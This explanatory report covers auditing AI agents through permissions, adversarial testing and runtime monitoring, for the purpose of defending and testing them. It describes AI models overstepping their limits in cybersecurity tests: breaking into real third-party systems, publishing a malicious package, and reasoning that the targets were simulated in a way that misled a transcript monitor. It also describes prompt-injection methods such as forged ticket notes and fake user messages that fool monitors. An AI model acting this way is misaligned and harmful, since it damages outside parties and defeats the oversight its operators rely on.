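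A case from August 2026 illustrates the same point with a human attacker. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Auto Mode, the Claude Code feature that replaces permission requests with an automatic safety check. An outside firm working for Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for Auto Mode, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries.

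*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model, on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that only disguised the wording almost never worked any more, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several rounds.

Anthropic argues that Shade represents a very permissive threat model, since real attackers risk detection with every attempt and usually can't practise on the exact scenario. This is a fair reason not to treat 56.87% as the rate a company should expect. It applies less well to the support agent, whose attackers know roughly what it does, can open tickets under several names, and can judge from each reply or refund how close they came. A monitor might notice an attacker who sends a hundred strange tickets, but an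 attacker who has practised on a home-made copy of the agent may need only a few.

### What zero successes can prove

Suppose an auditor sends the support agent 300 attack tickets and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

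(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. For *n* trials without a success, this upper bound is about 3/*n*.

A rate of 1% may sound low, but attackers can try more than once. At 1% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An attacker with the 100 tickets the threat model allows would then have a 63% chance of success. To bring that chance below 5%, the company would need to cut the attack's success rate to about 0.05% per attempt, and an auditor would need nearly 6,000 trials without a success to demonstrate that rate.

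Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but in real tests they often aren't. The Auto Mode test had 720 runs. If these were independent, the upper limit on the rate would be about 0.4%. But the test had only 72 different scenarios, and ten runs of the same attack on the same scenario will often end the same way. If they always did, the test would amount to only 72 independent trials, and the limit would be about 4%.

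Published results show that repeated attacks can succeed less often than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the model failed 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the formula would give 38% after ten and 99% after 100. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200, where the formula would predict near certainty.

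The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. If half of the possible attacks on an agent work 2% of the time and the other half never work, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it 100 times would then succeed in only about 43% of cases, because repetition doesn't help when the attack can't work. If every attack worked 1% of the time, the figure would be about 63%.

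An adaptive attacker causes the opposite error. They change the attack after each failure, so the chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next, and neither the 63% figure nor the auditor's 1% is then an upper limit.

The auditor's 1% is a limit on an average. Let D(a) be the share of the test that consists of attack *a*, and s(a) the chance that this attack works. The test estimates:

average success rate = Σ D(a) × s(a)

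The attacker can ignore those proportions and look for the attack with the largest s(a), which may have been extremely rare in the test or absent from it. If one wording in 10,000 always works and the rest never do, a test of 300 randomly chosen wordings would miss the working one 97% of the time. The auditor would correctly report an average below 1%, but anyone who found that wording would succeed every time. This is how Auto Mode could have a true score of 0.00% on one set of attacks and fail against Rehberger's most of the time.

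More trials from the same collection won't solve this problem. A report is more informative if it describes how skilled the testers were, what they knew, how long they worked and how many attempts they needed for their first success. A result such as "two experienced testers with the full instructions found nothing in 80 hours" doesn't guarantee that the agent is secure, but it indicates how much effort an attack might take. That effort may be small. AutoRedClaw generated successful attacks for less than $0.10 each, and criminals can use the same kind of automation.

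### Realism, judges and suspicion

An auditor learns little from even a strong attack if the test differs too much from the real deployment. Niu and colleagues criticise older benchmarks for running models in custom research software that lacks the memory, plugins and scheduling of commercial products. Li and colleagues add that many benchmarks give agents a special function for each service, while agents like OpenClaw usually work through a browser or a command line.

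Unrealistic tests can make an agent look better or worse than it is. If the test copy lacks the agent's memory feature, the audit will miss attacks that depend on memory. Anthropic's browser test can overstate the danger because it includes only environments in which the model is sure to encounter the attack, whereas a real agent might never open the page. The support agent reads every ticket, so its auditor can make the same assumption without exaggerating the danger. The auditor could make the copy more realistic by filling its queue with old tickets, stripped of personal details, and hiding the attacks among them.

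Mistakes in the set-up can also go unnoticed. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier tests of Claude models had used reasoning, because a default setting had changed. The auditor should confirm the configuration from the test logs rather than the plan.

A person or a program then has to judge whether each attack succeeded. A program that checks for a missing file or an unexpected payment gives the same answer every time, but it can still miss a successful attack. For example, SafeClawArena's search for canaries looks for the original string, so it could overlook a password that the agent had split up or encoded.

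Testers often use a language model to judge whether an attack has produced harmful text. When attacks rarely succeed, most of the successes it reports may be false, just as most of a monitor's alerts are. If one attack in 1,000 works and the judge wrongly marks 1% of the failures as successes, about ten of every 11 reported successes will be false. The jailbreak study reduced this problem by requiring at least four of five judging models to agree, although models with similar training may make the same mistakes. An auditor who has only 11 reported successes can read them all, along with a sample of the supposed failures, because a judge that is too lenient on the agent would miss real successes.

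Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempts to detect this suspicion from a model's internal activity. In automated audits, reviewers found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

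Those transcripts come from an audit of the models' general behaviour, not from injection tests, and cheema mainly complains that Anthropic didn't report how the suspicion changed what the models did. In an injection test, suspicion could lower or raise the attack's success rate. A suspicious model might watch more carefully for hidden instructions, which would make the agent look safer than it is, or it might follow a harmful instruction because it believes the money and customers are imaginary.

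An auditor can check for the effect by running the same attack in two versions of the test, one obviously artificial, with details such as a customer called Test User, and one that closely resembles real work. If the success rates differ, the result from the more realistic version deserves more weight. Equal rates are only weak evidence that the effect is absent, because the model may have recognised both as tests.

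### When a defence stops the agent from working

The auditor also needs to measure how well the agent does its job with each defence in place. An agent that rejects every refund has an attack success rate of zero for fraudulent refunds, but it also fails customers who are owed a refund.

Some of the safest results in the tests of the OpenClaw family came from giving up features. SeClaw blocks malicious plugins by excluding all plugins that come with skills, and it prevents six of the ten attacks on the agent's settings by offering fewer settings to change. Niu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between security and usefulness, and other products could match SeClaw's results only by dropping the same features. In the AutoRedClaw tests, the systems that kept attack success rates below 50% also lost significant functionality.

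Removing a feature can still be the right decision. A company that never uses plugins loses nothing by disabling them, and gains more protection than some active defences would provide. SeClaw's memory checks, for example, reduced the success rate of the relevant attacks by only about one percentage point on average.

The auditor can run the same honest tickets through the support agent with and without a proposed defence. Suppose a filter lowers the attack success rate from 3% to 1% but also causes the agent to leave 15% of genuine double charges unresolved. If the company receives 1,000 double-charge complaints for every attempted attack, the filter would leave about 7,500 customers without their money for each successful attack it prevents. That might be worthwhile if a successful attack could expose all 200,000 customer records, but probably not if the most an attacker could gain is a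 $40 refund.

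## Whether one audit can replace the others

Three audits cost more than one, so a company will want to know whether it could drop any of them. The case for keeping all three has three premises:

1. A permissions audit limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't identify which permitted action is wrong in a particular case.
2. Records show what an agent did, but not what a new attacker could make it do.
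3. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks don't prove that none remains.

The premises allow that a company can rule out some harms with the permissions audit alone, because an attacker can only make an agent do what its permissions allow. The support agent has no tool that deletes records, for example, so nobody needs to test whether a ticket could make it delete one. The dispute is about the harmful actions that remain possible after a company has cut permissions as far as it can.

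### Could tighter permissions settle it?

Suppose the company has adopted the limits its permissions audit suggested. The agent can open only the ticket author's record, refund no more than that customer paid, and email only the address on file. A customer who made a single $40 payment writes that the company charged him twice. The agent could refund the $40 without breaking any of these limits, even though he isn't owed a refund.

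One reply is that the limits are too loose. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues object that current authorisation systems grant a whole type of operation, such as transferring money, when a user's task implies only one instance, such as transferring $100 to Bob. In their scheme, submitting a task authorises only the operations it implies. If this worked reliably, an agent would rarely have permission to take a wrong action.

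A person or a program has to work out those operations from a request in ordinary language. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this, a task called permission-boundary inference. The model reads an instruction, inspects the computer where the task will run, and writes a policy listing the files the agent may read, change or run. The benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic command-line tasks with human-reviewed permissions. Programs check whether the agent can finish each task under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

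Frontier models both omitted necessary permissions and granted needless ones, so making them more cautious would reduce the needless grants but increase the omissions. Zabolotnii takes this as evidence that a company can't correct an agent's authority simply by granting more or less of it. Extra reasoning didn't help either, because it made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Some models settled on broad policies that exposed sensitive files, while others settled on tight policies that prevented the task from being completed.

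Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model work in two steps. It first simulates the task and lists everything it might need, then checks each entry and removes those it can't justify. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced attack success for every model tested. Models may therefore get better at writing policies, but for now somebody should check those policies.

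A problem that is harder to fix is that the necessary information may be missing. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) examined the automatic permission checkers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of actions that exceeded the user's authorisation, and neither stronger models nor more context consistently lowered those rates. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool output, so the checkers could only have guessed those rules.

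When the researchers stated the rules explicitly and reran the tasks, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. This is good evidence for the objection, but benchmark designers know where each task's boundaries lie. A company often discovers an unwritten rule only when an agent breaks it, and it needs records of the agent's work to notice the violation.

Models also make mistakes when they have the relevant information. *SudoBench* (2026) gives them pairs of requests, one authorised and one not, that look identical without information about authorisation. With labels showing where each request came from, the models refused 91.2% of the unauthorised requests but carried out only 58.0% of the authorised ones.

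A policy that fits the whole task can still be too broad for part of it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs a second file for one step of a job. With a fixed list of permitted files, the agent keeps access to that file for the rest of the run, so the paper proposes revoking access as soon as the step ends. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) adds that a single policy for a task can't give different authority to two agents working on it.

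Narrow permissions can remove most of the possible damage, but an agent that exercises judgement will always be permitted some wrong actions, however well the policy is written. The company could make its payment service refuse any double-charge refund unless its own records show two charges, which would stop the false claim above. But the support agent may also handle complaints about goods that arrived broken, and the company has no record of whether the customer is telling the truth. To permit only the correct refunds, the company would need a rule that decides every case correctly, and then it wouldn't need the agent's judgement.

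### Could the records stand in for attack tests?

An agent that serves the public will face real attackers. After a year, its records may contain many of their attempts against the live system, so a company might reasonably ask why it should pay testers to invent more.

One reason is that real attacks may be too few to support a conclusion. Suppose one in 10,000 of the support agent's tickets is an attack. A record of 250,000 tickets would then contain 25 attacks. If none succeeded, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 11%, by the same calculation used for the 300 failed attack tickets. That figure also assumes that the company recognised every attack, and successful attacks are the most likely to be missed. If a false claim about broken goods succeeded, the record would show an ordinary refund, and a reviewer might count it as good service.

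More traffic would narrow the estimate, but only for the attacks people already send to this configuration. It would reveal little about adaptive attacks that people design later, or about how a new model would have handled past tickets.

Unlike tests, real traffic contains situations the testers never imagined, such as the case of the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. This is a good reason to read the records, but reading them doesn't replace attack tests.

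### Could a secure design make the search unnecessary?

Many of the defences that adaptive attacks have broken rely on a model to recognise or ignore hostile text. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, instead use ordinary software to control what such text can influence. Both use the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison described in 2023. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the pattern keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context. A separate model without tools reads that data and returns values, such as an order number, which the harness can pass to a tool without showing them to the planning model.

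In CaMeL, the planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call against a policy, considering where the data in the call came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that this design treats the model as a black box, so the protection doesn't depend on training the model to resist injections. For the support agent, the planner would write the plan before any model had read the ticket, so a forged internal note couldn't add a step that emails out customer records.

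FIDES, which Costa and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attaches labels to data and carries them forward as the agent works. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label can state who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

T ⊔ U = U

readers(A ⊔ B) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

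Here ⊔ means "combined with" and ∩ means "the people on both lists".

| Data in the support agent | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's ticket | Untrusted | Alice and the company |
| Alice's payment history | Trusted | Alice and the company |
| Bob's payment history | Trusted | Bob and the company |
| A message using both payment histories | Trusted | The company only |
| A message using Alice's ticket and Bob's payment history | Untrusted | The company only |

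The harness would block both messages to Alice, however persuasive her ticket was. A policy could also require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo and found that it could perform a wide range of tasks securely, though it was modestly less useful than unprotected systems. Microsoft now offers FIDES as a component of its Agent Framework, so companies can use it in real products.

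If the labels, policies and enforcement code are all correct, no wording in a ticket can cause a flow of data that the policy forbids. Failed attacks could not prove this, however many there were. The objection is therefore correct for the harms that such a policy covers, and an auditor who keeps trying new wordings is wasting time and should instead check whether the labels, policies and code are correct.

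The labels have to be correct from the start. Customers can edit the name and address on their own records, so a harness that trusted everything in the customer database would also trust text an attacker had entered there. The labels also have to stay attached whenever the harness rewrites its data. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which, for 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, merging old memories preserved a claim but dropped the restrictions on its use. Labelling can also be too strict, because one untrusted line can cause an entire summary to be marked as untrusted and stop the agent from acting on any of it.

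FIDES's secrecy guarantee covers explicit flows, in which data or something computed from it moves from one place to another. It doesn't cover what Alice learns about Bob if the agent emails her "yes" when he has spent more than $500 and "no" otherwise, because neither word comes from his record. The labels also can't show that a customer is lying about broken goods, because they record where a statement came from, not whether it is true.

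Some tasks don't fit the separation well. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that nobody has tested how well these designs work in software repositories, where documentation often contains commands that an agent is supposed to run. A strict separation could block useful instructions along with malicious ones.

Finally, the enforcement has to cover the right cases. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that CaMeL's version of Python keeps features that make programs hard to analyse in advance. Zabolotnii's own experiment shows that even a strict rule can't stop a fault that no check detects. He built a gate for coding agents that let a change through only if every check passed, and improved it until it caught all 87 faults in his test set. A model from another company, which was given the policy but not the code, then wrote 79 new faults, and the gate let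 35 through. After he allowed for faults the gate wasn't designed to detect and for a flaw in the test, it had still missed 16 of 62, or about a quarter.

The test supports keeping the adversarial audit even for agents that are secure by design, with more of the effort going into labels, policies and code. However, the test was small, and the gate isn't CaMeL or FIDES.

### Joining code review to attack tests

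A fault in an agent's code is relevant to both the permissions audit, which examines what the code allows, and the adversarial audit, which tries to exploit the fault. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two audits in one automated process that runs before a company deploys an agent.

AgentLens first builds a graph from the agent's code and settings. The nodes are components such as tools, memory and the interface to the model, and the edges show which component calls or sends data to another. It then marks possible weaknesses on the graph, using public vulnerability reports and its own scan of the code, and records the agent's existing defences as constraints. Next, it searches for paths from places where outside text can enter to dangerous operations, such as running a command or querying a database.

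For each path, a language model writes an attack that takes the defences into account, then writes a realistic conversation of up to five turns to deliver it. AgentLens runs the conversation against the real agent with its defences in place and checks whether a violation occurs. Security experts review the results.

Lv and colleagues applied this to five open-source coding agents.

| Agent | Points marked as weak | Attack paths | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
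|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

They triggered all 44 vulnerabilities in a running agent, and 12 now have entries in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. The process took about 40 minutes per agent. The number of weak points was a poor predictor of the number of confirmed vulnerabilities. Goose had nearly ten times as many weak points as Roo-Code but only two more confirmed vulnerabilities, so an auditor who ranked the agents by static warnings would have misjudged them.

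One of the Aider cases shows how individually minor faults can combine. A project's README file gave an internal cloud address as the location of some documentation. Aider's code for detecting web addresses asked the user to confirm the request, but neither that code nor the code that fetched the page checked where the address led. Aider therefore sent a request to a service that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach.

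Lv and colleagues also compared AgentLens with AgentFuzz, which generates single prompts to trigger dangerous code, and with Agent Audit, the static analyser that traces data within functions. The figures are counts of vulnerabilities confirmed by a manual check.

| Agent tested | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Agent Audit flagged harmless dummy passwords in Langflow's test files. On Aider, none of AgentFuzz's 30 test messages reached a dangerous operation. AgentLens found fewer vulnerabilities in Aider when Lv and colleagues removed its graph, its information about defences or its multi-turn conversations, so the graph and the attacks both seem to contribute.

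In this comparison, the team ran the competing tools and judged the findings itself. Agent Audit also did very well on its own makers' benchmark, so an independent test could produce a different ranking. Lv and colleagues' test on OpenClaw is somewhat more convincing because it used 20 flaws that were already public. AgentLens found 15 of them with no false alarms. The underlying model might have seen the public reports in training, but on its own it found none of the flaws in one attempt and only two in each of two others.

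The count of 44 also depends on a broad threat model. In the Aider case, the user told the agent to fetch the suspicious address. A developer working alone would be less exposed to that flaw than a company whose agent takes requests from strangers.

AgentLens is the best evidence here for merging parts of two audits. But it doesn't assess whether an agent needs its permissions and has no records of what the agent did in real use. Lv and colleagues also say they can't establish how many vulnerabilities they missed.

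### The 2026 cybersecurity-test incidents

Cases in which an agent causes serious harm without an attacker are a harder test of the three-way division. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

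Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and downloaded and altered user records. An internal research model broke into another organisation's systems but stopped once it concluded they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. The model then broke into a third party's machine.

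A permissions audit had the best chance of preventing all four. An auditor could have found the open connection by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) lists validating every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Reading the documentation wouldn't have been enough, because neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew the connection was open.

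But a permissions audit wouldn't have revealed how the models would behave once connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. An auditor checking that set-up would have found the connection on the list of approved permissions.

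The evidence a runtime audit needed existed from the start, but nobody examined it properly for months. Anthropic began its review in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. A search of 141,006 runs found three incidents but left out some transcripts. A fourth, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

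Live monitoring might have stopped the models sooner. Anthropic tested several monitors on the first three incidents, including Claude Code's Auto Mode, which it hadn't built for this kind of failure. Another of the monitors reviews transcripts afterwards. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also unusually reckless actions like these.

| Model in the incident | Actions that Auto Mode would have blocked | Result from the later transcript monitor |
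|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught the incident, probably only because the model described the harm |

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the transcript monitor to classify its actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose from 1% to about 50%. Attackers could exploit the same weakness. Zabolotnii cites an experiment by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, in which a fake user message lowered a monitor's average score for a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7 out of ten. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors, built to detect escapes from test environments, reliably caught the behaviour.

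Even a careful reading of the records led to the wrong conclusion at first. In July, Anthropic accepted the models' statements that they believed the targets were simulated, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September, after experiments and a closer reading, it had concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the tool results one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real in only about 1% of cases.

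Researchers also replayed part of the Opus 4.7 run with small changes. In the unmodified version, the model acted against the real company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Those figures couldn't have come from the original record, because nobody had given the model such a notice.

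Adversarial tests before release also missed this weakness. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within scope. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The weakness was therefore easy to trigger once somebody had thought of the scenario. The percentages may not apply to real conditions, since the models took those actions only when they correctly treated some part of the scenario as fake.

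An adversarial audit should therefore include legitimate but impossible tasks as well as hostile text. For example, the auditor could ask the support agent to resolve a complaint while the payment service is down, and see whether it makes up a refund confirmation or tries another route. All four incidents happened during tests, so the test environment needs its own permissions audit.

### Is three the right number?

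OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. The matches between risks and audits in this table are a judgement, not part of OWASP's list.

| OWASP risk | Audit most likely to find it | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Adversarial | Good |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | Adversarial if there is an attacker, runtime if not | Good |
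| Identity and privilege abuse | Permissions | Good |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Permissions, for what a component can reach | Poor, because the origin and updates of a component need separate checks |
| Unexpected code execution | Permissions and adversarial together | Good |
| Memory and context poisoning | Adversarial, with runtime records of where each memory came from | Good |
| Insecure communication between agents | Permissions for authentication, adversarial for forged messages | Fair |
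| Cascading failures | Runtime, if the records cover every system involved | Poor, because the failure can spread beyond the agent under audit |
| Exploitation of people's trust in agents | Adversarial, with human participants | Poor, because most tests include no people |
| Rogue agents | Runtime, with adversarial tests of difficult but honest tasks | Fair |

Supply chain risks don't fit well into these audits because they concern who made a component and how its updates arrive. A permissions audit can show that a new skill may read customer records, and an adversarial audit can test the current version, but neither shows whether somebody could take over the author's account and publish a malicious update. The company needs to check signatures and pin the version it uses, which is ordinary supply chain work and may belong to a different team.

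An audit that covers only one agent can miss failures that cascade between agents. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which faults spread further as chains of agents grew longer, and in which automatic retries repeated errors instead of fixing them. If another company's agent acted on the support agent's emails, auditors at each company might find nothing wrong with their own system while the two together produced thousands of bad orders.

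Problems that fit poorly into the three audits could justify additional audits of suppliers, connected systems and the people who rely on agents, but they don't make any of the three redundant. Three audits are reasonable for examining a single agent, though they don't cover everything that could go wrong around it.

Nian and colleagues also divide the work into three parts, but by time. "Detect" means inspecting code and configuration before deployment, "enforce" means checking actions as they happen, and "recover" means reconstructing events afterwards. In their example, an agent emails out information it should have kept private. Before deployment, a scan could have flagged that the email tool kept no structured log. During the run, a checkpoint could have stopped the message and recorded the decision. Afterwards, an investigator could establish who or what was responsible, but only from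 the evidence that survived.

Their scheme better explains why a gap in the logs is so serious, because nobody can go back and record a missing field. It also separates stopping an action from investigating it later, both of which use runtime evidence. But it has no clear place for adversarial audits. These usually happen before deployment but test a running agent, and "detect" covers only code, settings and other files.

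Nian and colleagues report that an Agent Audit scan of six well-known open-source projects produced 617 security findings, 64% of them under tool misuse. Without attack tests, nobody knows how many of these an attacker could exploit. Lv and colleagues manually checked the same tool's warnings about Langflow and confirmed none, although its warnings about Aider included three real vulnerabilities.

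## When each audit is done and how its findings feed the others

A company needs to repeat the three audits because some of the evidence doesn't exist until the agent is running, and some goes out of date when the agent changes. The sequence below follows the order in which the evidence becomes available. It is a proposal, not a published standard.

| Stage | Leading audit | Evidence it needs | Decision it supports |
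|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Permissions | Planned tools, credentials and tasks | Which access to build |
| Testing before release | Adversarial | An isolated copy and a list of harmful actions within its reach | Whether to release, and with what limits |
| Limited release | Runtime | Full traces of a few hundred real tickets | Whether to give the agent more work |
| Full operation | Runtime, with scheduled permissions reviews | Traces, alerts and usage records | Which runs to investigate and which access to remove |
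| Change | Permissions, then any others the change reopens | A comparison of the old and new configurations | Whether the new version may go live |
| Incident | Runtime | Saved traces, memory and settings | What to repair and when to resume |
| Retirement | Permissions | A list of every credential and connection | Whether the agent's access has really ended |

### From design to full operation

The permissions audit is the main audit at the design stage because access is easiest to change before other software depends on it. If engineers build the support agent's record tool around a credential for all 200,000 records, narrowing that access later means rewriting and retesting the tool. For tools from outside suppliers, the Frontier Model Forum describes directories of vetted tools and a sandbox for testing any others before they get access to real data.

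The adversarial audit comes next, once someone has checked that the test copy is isolated. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, tells companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. It recommends having both people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment, but using AI attackers only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems.

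A limited release then tests the agent with real customers. Suppose the support agent handles 500 tickets while a person approves every refund and email, and an auditor reads every trace and finds no mistakes. Using the same calculation as for failed attacks, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 0.6%. At 250,000 tickets a year, that rate would mean about 1,500 bad runs. A clean trial of this size therefore supports running a larger one, but only weakly supports removing the approvals. The auditor should also count the bad actions that the approver stopped, because nobody will stop similar actions once the approvals end.

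The limited release is also the time to fix the logs. For each written policy, the auditor can try to decide from ten real traces whether the agent complied. If the traces lack a field needed to decide, engineers can add it before the company collects a year of records that can't be checked for compliance.

### What the auditors hand to one another

The testers take their goals from the permissions auditor's list of harmful actions the agent could take. For the support agent, these include disclosing another customer's record, paying a refund the company doesn't owe and saving a false rule to memory. The people who run the monitor can use the same list to choose which calls need a rule and which fields the log must include.

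Testers can help the monitoring team too. They know when each of their attacks took place, so the company can count how many raised an alarm. The monitoring team can also give the testers suspicious tickets from real operation, with personal details removed, to adapt into new attacks.

At the design stage, for example, the support agent's auditor notes that the email tool accepts any address. The company keeps it that way because some customers want receipts sent to their accountants. The auditor therefore asks the testers to try to get a canary from one customer's record sent to an outside address. They put forged internal notes in 200 tickets, and three succeed. The testers give the engineers those three tickets, the traces and the exact configuration.

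The engineers change the email tool so that it no longer takes an address from the model. The harness now looks up the address on file for whoever opened the ticket, and an employee handles requests involving accountants.

The testers try again with the same goal but new wording. One of them, writing as an ordinary customer, persuades the agent to include Bob's record in its reply. The canary arrives at the tester's own address, which the new limit allows because it is on file. The engineers finish the repair by restricting the record tool to the ticket author's own record.

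The monitoring team adds a rule that compares the address on every message in the mail server's log with the address on file. The new limit should make a mismatch impossible, so the rule should never raise an alert. If it does, someone has probably removed or bypassed the limit, and the alert deserves immediate attention.

Finally, the engineers add regression tests, which run before each new version goes live to check that old faults haven't returned. One test resends the forged notes to the whole agent. Another calls the email tool directly with an outside address and confirms that the call is blocked. A third checks that an ordinary customer still gets a reply.

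The direct call is the most informative of these because it shows in one attempt whether the limit still works. The forged notes worked only 1.5% of the time, so the engineers would need to send about 200 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the weakness again. A new model might also ignore the notes, and the test would then pass even if somebody had removed the limit.

### Scheduled access reviews

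Once the agent is in full operation, its permissions need regular review. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, gives a concrete procedure:

1. An automated tool, IAM Access Analyzer, checks every agent's permissions. It reports access that is too broad, and access that the activity log shows the agent hasn't used.
2. A second tool alerts the security team almost immediately when anyone changes an agent's permissions.
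3. Each week, the team reviews the findings, starting with the most severe, and turns them into requests for changes.
4. At intervals that depend on the agent's risk, people hold a formal review. They compare the findings with usage records, document what they changed and sign off.

AWS considers both the automation and the human review necessary. Automated findings achieve nothing if nobody acts on them, while purely manual reviews happen too rarely to catch changes in time. People also have information that the tools lack, such as whether work starting next month will require a permission that is currently unused. AWS warns against reviewing only once a year but leaves the interval to the company. It counts agents that can change production data as high-risk, so a monthly review would be reasonable for the support agent.

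Usage records can miss permissions that are broader than an agent needs. The support agent reads customer records all day, so a report on unused permissions would not flag its database credential, even though each ticket requires only one record. An attacker's successful requests also count as use, so use doesn't prove that the agent needs a permission.

Trimming can also remove permissions that the agent rarely uses but does need. Suppose it has to refund a foreign-currency payment about five times a year, at random times. In a 90-day review period, the expected number of uses is 5 × 90/365 ≈ 1.23, and the chance of seeing none is:

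P(no use in 90 days) = e^(−1.23) ≈ 0.29

A company that cut every permission unused for 90 days would have a 29% chance of removing this one at its first review. With a full year of records, the chance falls to about 0.7%. Seasonal needs are harder to catch, since a permission used only for the January sales would look unused from February to December.

The company can limit the harm from such mistakes by suspending a permission before deleting it. If the agent then attempts a foreign-currency refund, the payment service rejects it and sends the case to an employee, who can complete the refund or restore the permission. The employee should decide from the payment record rather than the agent's explanation, which a hostile ticket could have prompted.

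A company could go further and revoke each permission as soon as a task ends, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that this could make agents less useful for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day.

### Changes that make an audit out of date

Audit results apply to one configuration. This table shows which audits a change reopens.

| Change | What may no longer be true | Audits to reopen |
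|---|---|---|
| New model version | The attack results, and the monitor's error rates | Adversarial and runtime |
| New tool | The list of possible actions and combinations | Permissions first, then adversarial, plus new logging |
| New skill | What the agent can run, and whose instructions it follows | Permissions and adversarial |
| New data source | Who can put text in front of the model, and what the agent could leak | Permissions and adversarial |
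| New standing instructions | The agent's tasks, and how it responds to attacks | Adversarial, plus permissions if the tasks changed |
| Tool description altered after approval | What the model reads about the tool, and perhaps what the tool does | All three |

A new model version doesn't change what the credentials allow, so the permissions audit stays valid unless a model also writes the access rules. If the vendor offers fixed versions, the company should choose one so that the model can't change without the company's knowledge.

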